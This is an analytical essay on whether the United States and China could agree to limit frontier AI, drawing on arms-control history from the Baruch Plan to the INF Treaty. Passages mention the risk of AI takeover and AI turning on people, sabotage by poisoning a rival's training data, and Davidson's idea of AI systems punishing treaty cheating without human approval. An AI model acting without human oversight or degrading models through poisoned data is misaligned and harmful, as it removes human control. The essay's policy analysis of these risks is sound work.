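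Maximum pressure would also take time to widen the lead, because a lead cannot grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower stops completely. Going from eight months to 18 would therefore take at least ten months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. Frontier development would continue throughout, perhaps until AI research is fully automated.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also want to use pressure, but they would offer Beijing much more than McGuire would. They expect China to reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to win a deal that binds both countries. In the example, such a threat would make refusal worse for China while still offering it a fair share.

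### Pausing first and negotiating from there

The AI Futures Project would start with restraint and use pressure only if needed. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the deal it recommends, called Plan A. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. AI companies publish their research. The governments set a ceiling on AI abilities and raise it together, then hold it for some years at the level of top human experts. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have.

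According to Astral Codex Ten, the group gives several reasons why Beijing would agree. Chinese leaders would be losing the race, would share American worries that AI was moving too fast and disrupting society, and would be unable to rule out human extinction. They would not have to trust Washington, because the inspections are meant to make the deal worthwhile even for a government that expects the other to cheat if it can. Published research would also help Chinese companies reach the frontier. Kokotajlo counts this as an aim of the plan because he does not want a few companies or one country to control the strongest AI.

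Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out the sequence the group now favours. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The group thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much too short for the United States to buy that time alone. The United States would turn to Plan B only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened. It would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises Plan B more bluntly as fighting China, including by sabotage.

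An early American pause is a costly signal of the kind Kydd described. Suppose a failed pause cut the American chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.65. The race would then be worth 0.52 to the United States, down from 0.6, and that loss makes the signal believable. But the race would be worth 0.28 to China, up from 0.2, which gives China a reason to prolong the talks without signing. Kokotajlo answers that a slower America would also slow China, so the United States would lose less from a failed pause.

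The project's members favor Plan A, but they put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent.

### Why Beijing might hold out

Beijing might see a freeze as a trap because it would leave China in second place. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet decline. Zvi reports a similar view from one of Plan A's critics, who thinks that China might accept equality in AI but never a deal that locked in American superiority. In the example, Beijing would then insist on at least 0.5, even though racing is worth only 0.2 to it. The United States could agree to that only if r were at least one third. In earlier cases, the Soviet Union refused a nuclear freeze while it was behind, but Japan accepted a lower naval ratio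 in 1922.

Plan A tries to avoid the problem by letting China catch up to a common ceiling. But a country that expects to catch up anyway might prefer to wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would accept a lag in compute, and therefore in models, for about ten years while it built its chip industry. Meanwhile, it would try to get ahead in using AI, where its strength in manufacturing and infrastructure helps.

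China's case for waiting depends on how long the race will last. Suppose China could have 0.35 now, or wait until it had caught up and get 0.5. Waiting is better if Beijing thinks there is less than a 30 percent chance that the race will be lost or end in catastrophe before then. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. A government that believed this would see a ten-year plan to catch up as hopeless, while one that expected slow progress would see little reason to sign. The enforced-tie argument therefore works only if Beijing believes that the race will be short and that the United States is ahead.

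To accept an enforced tie, Beijing must also believe that coming second would be a disaster. The example assumes this by making defeat worth 0. If coming second were worth 0.3 to China, racing would be worth 0.38, and China would reject the tie worth 0.35 that it accepted before. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) suggests that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of official policy. If China's leaders measure success by factories and exports, they may not think they are losing.

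Pressure could make waiting more attractive by speeding up China's efforts to do without foreign technology. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford University, points out that the plan guiding Chinese policy through 2030 is the first since the United States and its partners restricted chip sales. It is hard to tell how much the controls added to these efforts, because Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before. The results so far are modest, since Huawei still makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Tighter controls would probably slow China down more than they sped it up over two or three years, but they might not over ten.

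### Why Washington might refuse

Goldstein and Salib illustrate the leader's position with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Two runners at the starting line should agree to call off the race. A runner who begins half a mile from the finish, with the rival ten miles away, may do better to run. They also suggest that an AI race might have momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. In that case, a leader has more reason to continue the further ahead it gets. This is a problem for McGuire's plan, because the American lead that would make China willing to negotiate would also make the United States less interested in negotiating.

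How far ahead is too far depends on the danger. In the worked example, a leader prefers an even split to racing when

r ≥ 1 − 1/(2q).

With q at 0.75, a country should accept the draw only if r, the risk of catastrophe, is at least one third. With q at 0.9, the threshold is four ninths. Once the risk reaches one half, even a country certain to win should accept the draw. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not, under current conditions, that AI systems would turn on people. Anyone who holds that view should want an even split however long the American lead is. At 15 percent, the figure in Roussel and colleagues' model, the United States should accept an even split only if it puts its chance of winning below 59 percent. Much of the dispute between the AI Futures Project and the supporters of maximum pressure may therefore be about the size of r, although they also disagree about whether China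 would keep its word.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks no set of terms would suit both capitals. Beijing would be attracted by access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington is least likely to concede these. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. The example shows that this conflict need not rule out a deal, since a lopsided split can leave both sides better off. But the two governments would have to care more about avoiding catastrophe than about their rank, which is hard to divide. Zvi also doubts that an acceptable bargain exists if China insists on equality, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them urgent.

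### When the deal shifts the balance

A split that suits both sides when they sign may not suit them later. Suppose they agree on 0.65 for the United States and 0.35 for China, and China then catches up until each side would have an even chance in a new race, worth 0.4 to each. China would no longer accept 0.35 and could threaten to leave unless it got more. The United States might end up with as little as 0.4, when racing at the start would have been worth 0.6.

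A promise from Beijing never to reopen the terms would not bind a later government. This is a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to reach a deal they would both like because one of them will grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. The side that is ahead foresees this and has a motive to act while it still leads.

If there is no deal and automated AI research widens the American lead, China's bargaining position will get worse every month. That gives China a reason to settle early, but also a reason to attack early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb.

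The AI Futures Project's remedy is to make the deal reversible. If it broke down, the data centres built under it would be destroyed, returning the two countries to roughly their original balance. Davidson doubts this would work completely. Destroying the new chips would restore the American advantage in compute, but China would keep the algorithms it had learned from published research, and very likely the chip technology too. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win than it is today. Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by far more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

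### Who would hold the tie in place

No court or police force can enforce a tie between the two countries, so one or both of them must enforce it by threat. In McGuire's version, the threat comes mainly from the United States, which would use its stronger models to detect and punish Chinese cheating. China would have no comparable way to punish American cheating, so Beijing would have only a weak guarantee that the United States would comply.

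Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff to arise without any treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw its rival bidding for dominance would regard this as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival kept control of its AI, and would disable the project. It could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Building large data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

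The authors think that these threats already restrain both countries, and they have little faith in agreements without them: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". But they think some agreements could make the standoff safer. Governments could specify what would provoke each kind of attack, keep data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre running ordinary customer services.

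The threat of sabotage would give the leader a reason to settle that it otherwise lacks. In the first worked example, the United States values the race at 0.6. A one-in-six chance that China would wreck a winning project and leave the United States with nothing would lower that value to 0.5, making an even split just as good. But the leader has to believe the threat. American companies have continued to train stronger models since the paper appeared in March 2025, so they apparently do not expect their work to provoke sabotage.

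Critics worry that the threat could fail and lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM invites military escalation. If AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles could stop them, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post calls the arrangement a "profoundly uneasy balance" that could lead to war. It proposes a treaty that would restrict AI only when models came close to posing a global threat. Under either arrangement, the two countries would have to agree on when AI had become that dangerous. This is harder than detecting missiles in the air, which radar can do, because experts disagree about which AI project is about to become dangerous.

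Plan A combines a treaty with a threat of destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them an encrypted signal. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. Either side could then shut down the other's AI if it caught the other cheating.

Davidson's main doubt is whether either country would actually punish the other for cheating. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear strike would here stop the victim from punishing the cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. It would gain little, because the United States might already have copied its new models elsewhere. China would also go from having about half as much compute as the United States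 to a tenth as much, since each country would fall back on the older chips it had kept in storage. The destruction would go beyond data centres, because the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy.

Hesitation would grow more dangerous over time. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. A burst of progress that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that deliberated for a few days could find that the race was over. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems might carry out the punishment without human approval, which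 would mean trusting AI with the decision to bomb another country's property.

Davidson leans towards a different design, in which the two countries stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. A breakdown would then be less sudden, and cheating would bring a smaller advantage. However, software ideas leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and AI that improves through software may be harder to understand and control than AI that improves through more compute. But a limit on chips is easier to reverse than a build-up, which governments could undo only by demolishing data centres.

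## American and Soviet agreements reached despite distrust

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear weapons for roughly 25 years after 1945. In that time it turned down several American offers to stop or slow the race, though a country that is losing would seem to have good reason to settle. It did sign two agreements in 1963, while still behind, and from 1972 it signed others that capped and later cut the main nuclear forces. These agreements are the nearest historical match for a joint AI regime because the two governments were rivals, each expected the other to cheat, and no higher authority could enforce a bargain between them.

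### Two offers that Moscow refused

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity in the world and search for secret ones. The United States would give up its bombs once that system was working. In his speech, printed in *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch wanted the work to proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next. The officials who drafted the original plan had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

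Each side feared making concessions first. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in June 1946, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If the plan collapsed halfway, the Americans would keep the weapons and the know-how. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones. Under that proposal, the United States would have disarmed with no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

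Papers from Stalin's files, described by the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that better terms would not have saved the Baruch Plan. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway doubts that he wanted or expected an agreement. Ten of the 12 members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. Forty years later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin believed Truman would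 never give up his either.

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number and characteristics of strategic delivery vehicles, the long-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. The United States had several times as many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have preserved a large American lead. In a declassified history compiled as Johnson left office, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) concluded that Moscow "was not willing to accept measures which preserved U.S. nuclear superiority".

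Soviet diplomats also complained about inspection. When the Americans presented their verification plan in August 1964, the Soviet side called it excessive, although the plan did not require either country to open its existing stocks. The Soviet ambassador hinted that something might be possible if Washington dropped inspections altogether. In March, another Soviet ambassador had described the traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The two objections are hard to separate, because inspectors would have seen how far behind the Soviet Union was. Moscow rejected another American proposal, to stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, partly because it might reveal the size of Soviet stocks. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* attributes that refusal to Soviet concern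 that the stockpile was still too small.

The two governments did take some parallel measures. In April 1964 President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, each announced cuts in bomb material production, with no inspections. American officials later doubted that the Soviet Union had kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors, but they had no way to check. Matching cuts in military budgets lasted only until the United States escalated the war in Vietnam.

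### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

The hotline was the easiest agreement to reach. In 1962 the United States proposed a group of measures against accidental war, including advance notice of large military movements and observers at key points. The Soviet Union would accept most of them only as part of general disarmament, but on 20 June 1963 it agreed to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The link did not limit weapons or expose secrets, so it hardly mattered which country was ahead in the arms race. President Johnson and Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

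*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the argument over verifying a nuclear test ban to a 1958 conference of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists in Geneva. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The two sides argued for five years about how many inspections to allow.

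Washington first asked for about 20 inspection visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By April 1963 it was asking for seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three. The difference mattered because fewer visits meant a lower chance of catching a secret test. Suppose there were 100 unidentified tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty visits would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one test, seven would have a 53 percent chance, and three would have a 27 percent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first.

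Khrushchev worried more about spying than about the arithmetic. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to worry, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. His concern illustrates the trade-off between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Each country could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own instruments, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The United States had suggested a partial ban in 1959. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty for one.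 Khrushchev rejected a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, so something other than verification must have changed his mind.

The 1963 test ban treaty had several possible causes, including fear after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's conciliatory speech that June, and China. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing, which was determined to test its own bomb and saw the talks as directed against it. Kennedy had told Harriman to sound out the Soviets about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China therefore encountered arms control early on as its target, which may help explain why Chinese strategists distrust it.

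The treaty did little to restrict either military. Each went on developing weapons through underground tests, which became routine. Methods for verifying a full ban kept improving, and by 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) judged that three inspections a year would be as effective as seven had been in 1963, as one would expect if better instruments had cut the number of unidentified tremors by a little more than half. By then Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections, and Moscow was refusing to allow any. American military leaders had also turned against a full ban because they wanted to test warheads for new missiles. In 1968 they asked Washington to stop seeking further restrictions, so that it would not be "confronted by a Soviet acceptance". The dispute over inspections had hidden that parts of the American government did not want a full ban on any terms.

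### The unequal ceilings of 1972

The Soviet Union built missiles quickly after 1964, and the idea of a freeze returned in a different form. The two governments agreed in the summer of 1968 to hold Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the start until late 1969. The talks ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972 with one agreement on defensive missiles and another on offensive missiles.

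The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm those defences. When the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued in 1967 that offensive weapons were more cost-effective than defences, he shocked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who had come unprepared. In 1972 the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on defences. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, each country could have two defensive sites with 100 launchers at each. The two sides also agreed to discuss specific limits on any future defences based on new physical principles.

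The other agreement, a five-year interim deal, froze the number of offensive missile launchers at unequal levels, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The United States accepted the lower numbers because it was not building more launchers and the Soviet Union was. According to Russian Life (2007), the Soviet Union was adding about 200 ICBMs a year, while the American total had not grown since 1967. At that rate, the Soviet lead would have grown by another thousand over the agreement's five years. In *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), American officials argued that the real choice was whether to stop the Soviet advantage from growing. The United States also led in areas that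 the freeze left out, which kept the two sides at rough parity. It had more long-range bombers, and it was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

The negotiators had made sure that neither country would need to admit inspectors. Each would rely on national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment against them. A standing commission would handle compliance questions. This arrangement determined what the agreement could limit, because satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads each missile carried. The Americans wanted to ban ICBMs on mobile launchers because these would be hard to count. The Soviets refused, and the final text left mobile missiles out.

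The US government had been slow to rely on satellites to verify arms agreements. In 1964 the arms control agency was more willing to do so than the CIA and the Defense Department, and the dispute continued for years. In August 1968 President Johnson approved a proposal that the United States could verify with its own monitoring alone, after his advisers told him it would reveal serious violations in time to respond.

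The drafting of principles for the talks that autumn also shows how much rank mattered. The Soviet side asked for "equal security". The US Defense Department wanted to delete "equal", fearing it might imply equal numbers of weapons. The Americans settled on a draft in which security would be "assured equally for both sides".

### Missiles destroyed and inspectors admitted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing a whole class of weapons. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 by bringing American missiles to Europe, some of which could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes. Moscow walked out of the talks that year. It returned in 1985 and, under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted Ronald Reagan's 1981 proposal that neither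 side have any such missiles.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles and gave up more, destroying 1,846 by June 1991 while the United States destroyed 846. Inspectors checked the declared numbers at the start, watched the destruction, and for 13 years could visit declared sites at short notice. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk. The factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, so inspectors could measure large containers as they left and X-ray part of the contents. Soviet inspectors did the equivalent job outside a private contractor's plant in Magna, Utah.

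The United States became more cautious about inspections once the Soviet Union accepted them. It had asked for the right to inspect any site at any time. When the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree in 1987, American intelligence agencies and weapons makers objected to having Soviet visitors, and the treaty limited inspections to declared sites.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in July 1991 after nine years of interrupted talks, covered the long-range forces that SALT had frozen. Under the treaty's counting rules, each side had slightly more than 10,000 warheads. Each agreed to cut to 6,000, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers, within seven years of the treaty taking effect. The treaty allowed 12 kinds of on-site inspection. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads in its front section, while covers hid the details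 of the warheads' design. The two sides also exchanged data from missile flight tests.

### Crisis, parity or better verification

| Case | Who was ahead | Main fears | How to check | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | US, with a monopoly | Disarming first; secret bomb-making | International inspectors | Stalin wanted his own bomb |
| Freeze, 1964 (failed) | US | Permanent inferiority; hidden missiles | Some on-site inspection | Moscow would not fix the gap |
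| Hotline, 1963 | Hardly mattered | War by accident | Nothing to check | Cheap, and a crisis had just shown the need |
| Test ban, 1963 | US overall | Fallout; spying; more nuclear states | Each side's own instruments | Underground tests left out; Cuba; the split with China |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Roughly even | Endless build-up; a first strike | Satellites | Parity, and limits on visible things |
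| INF, 1987 | Soviet Union, in this class | Surprise attack in Europe | On-site inspection | NATO's missiles; Gorbachev |
| START I, 1991 | Roughly even | Cost and danger of huge arsenals | On-site inspection and shared data | Parity; the end of the Cold War |

McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration, emphasizes the Cuban missile crisis most. He writes that nuclear talks between the two countries produced "zero substantive results" before it, and then two agreements within about nine months. This overstates the contrast, although the timing is right and no earlier treaty limited either country's nuclear forces. From late 1958 until September 1961, both countries stopped testing nuclear weapons under an informal moratorium, which restrained them more than the 1963 hotline agreement did. In December 1959, they and ten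 other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each of these countries inspect any station there at any time. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history lists it among arms control agreements. The treaty was easier to accept because neither country had weapons in Antarctica to hide, but Moscow did agree to unlimited inspections there three years before the missile crisis.

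The Cuban missile crisis was not enough to produce agreements on harder subjects. Khrushchev still refused more than three inspections in the spring of 1963, his government rejected the freeze in 1964, and the two countries did not cap their missiles until 1972. Other crises set negotiations back. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, when a test ban was close, and the summit that might have completed it failed. The moratorium ended in 1961 during a confrontation over Berlin. A frightening AI accident might bring the United States and China together, as McGuire thinks possible, but it could as easily lead each to blame the other.

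Parity better explains when the Soviet Union accepted limits. It refused every limit on its main forces while it was behind, then accepted such limits in 1972 and 1991, when the two sides were about even. It had gained by waiting, going from its first bomb test in 1949 to having more ICBMs than the United States by 1972. A government in Beijing that thinks it can catch up could conclude that it should wait too. But parity was not necessary for a narrow agreement such as the test ban, which the Soviet Union signed when it was well behind. And in 1987 the two sides agreed to eliminate a class of missiles even though they had very different numbers of them. An AI freeze at today's abilities would look to China like the freeze the United States offered the Soviet Union in 1964. A common ceiling that both countries could reach would be closer to the later treaties.

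Better verification clearly helped the two countries reach agreements, but new instruments were only part of the reason. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so they were already available when Johnson proposed his freeze. By 1972, the United States had become willing to rely on them and to limit only what they could detect. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the 1980s more because of Gorbachev than because of any invention. In most of these cases, negotiators made an agreement verifiable by narrowing what it covered.

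Seven cases involving the same two countries are not enough to separate these causes. Between 1964 and 1972, the Soviet Union caught up with the United States, satellites improved, Moscow changed its leaders, and China became a Soviet enemy. Any of these might have mattered most. The list also omits bargains that nobody proposed. The cases do show that rivals who expect cheating can still sign binding limits, some of them severe. They cannot be used to estimate the odds that the next attempt will succeed, and whether the signatories kept their word is a separate question.

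### How AI differs from missiles

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and were their only buyers. Private companies built American missiles, but the Pentagon paid for them and could make a contractor accept Soviet inspectors at its gate. AI developers, by contrast, sell to millions of customers, and a limit on their work would cost them and their investors money. The closest nuclear parallel is civilian atomic energy. When the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, Japan thought the existing inspection system was intrusive enough to endanger the Japanese nuclear industry. Germany and Italy feared that France would escape inspection and gain a commercial advantage. The treaty survived these objections after long bargaining over the inspection rules.

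Negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also had to decide how to treat nuclear explosives for civilian digging and mining, which the United States was then developing. Such a device is indistinguishable from a bomb, so the treaty banned both for countries without nuclear weapons. Countries could accept this because nobody yet made money from nuclear excavation. Frontier AI models also have both civilian and military uses, but a great deal of money already depends on them.

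Missiles were also easy to count, because a silo is large, stays in one place and can't be copied. Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalents in AI, and McGuire thinks any AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify. He may be too pessimistic about limits on hardware, but the weights of a trained model are a file that fits on a few hard drives. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which covered the weapons that were hardest to count of any Cold War agreement, had no inspections and fared badly.

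AI also differs from missiles in how fast it advances. SALT took two and a half years to negotiate, and even missile technology advanced faster than the talks. In August 1968, American officials preparing for the talks decided to go ahead with tests of missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. That October, the arms control agency's deputy director warned that the talks might fail if they came after such tests. The talks did come after the tests, and the 1972 agreement did not limit multiple warheads, so both sides could add thousands of them without building new launchers. McGuire estimates that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. At that pace, it would grow about 180-fold during a negotiation as long as SALT.

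The nuclear treaties also had a safety margin that an AI agreement might lack. In 1965 the arms control agency argued that any secret tests small enough to escape detection were unlikely to affect the strategic balance. Three years later the Defense Department judged that the United States could still destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation even if Moscow abandoned a missile agreement. Because the arsenals were so large, a cheater would have needed years to gain a decisive advantage, so moderately good verification was enough. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a cheater could gain such an advantage in a year or less.

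## Treaties that were cheated on, abandoned or refused

Washington and Moscow signed binding limits even though each expected the other to cheat, and several times they were right. Other governments complied with a treaty for years and then openly withdrew. Americans who doubt that China would honour an AI deal usually point to secret violations. China has more reason to worry that the United States would openly withdraw, as it has from four major arms agreements since 2002.

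### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids governments to develop, produce or transfer germs and toxins as weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union, the United States and others signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that it was the only treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction until the Chemical Weapons Convention more than 20 years later.

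The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Moscow was beginning to expand it massively when it signed the treaty. In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the historian Milton Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large military testing ground. The sites belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at its height. At least nine sites could make agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox by the hundreds of tons, and Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

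The convention has no inspectors and gave nobody the right to look for any of this. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but from above a plant that produces anthrax looks much like one that produces vaccine, and some Biopreparat sites also made real medicines.

An accident in April 1979 nearly exposed the programme. Anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government questioned this in 1980, but scientists outside government argued about it for another decade, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson thought the meat story plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow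 strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector, provided the proof that satellites could not. He directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, and in October 1989 he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France. British intelligence questioned him for several years, and the public did not learn his name until 1994. He described, among other things, a strain of plague that resisted antibiotics. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to open the sites, and in 1991 a joint team toured four of them and found freshly cleaned laboratories. "These people just sat there and lied to us," a British inspector recalled in an interview quoted by CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted to the programme in 1992, but some of the work continued. The US State Department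 has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme.

Soviet scientists also feared being cheated. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that until he toured old American sites in December 1991, he had believed the Americans were secretly making germ weapons. American intelligence had encouraged that belief by feeding Moscow false information. Leitenberg calls the deception "patently counterproductive", but after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists he concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

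Governments later spent more than six years drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected them in July 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. American officials argued that inspections would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories and would still miss a determined cheat. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets.

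### A radar, a missile and a banned gas

Outsiders discovered other violations in time to respond. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, facing north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

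The United States called the radar a violation, stayed in the treaty, and later refused to conclude START until the radar was gone. The Soviet government stopped construction in 1987 and agreed two years later to demolish it. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site to save money, because the permitted sites were in the far north, where building on permafrost would have cost much more. The six years of argument did little harm because the radar never went into operation.

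The INF Treaty ended worse. Its ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres and stayed in force after inspections ended in 2001. By American accounts, Russia began flight-testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The treaty let a country test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had concealed the 9M729's purpose by firing it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

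The Obama administration raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia denied any violation, put the missile's range at 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with launchers in Romania. Russia had several battalions of the missile in service by the end of 2018 and kept the missile after the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

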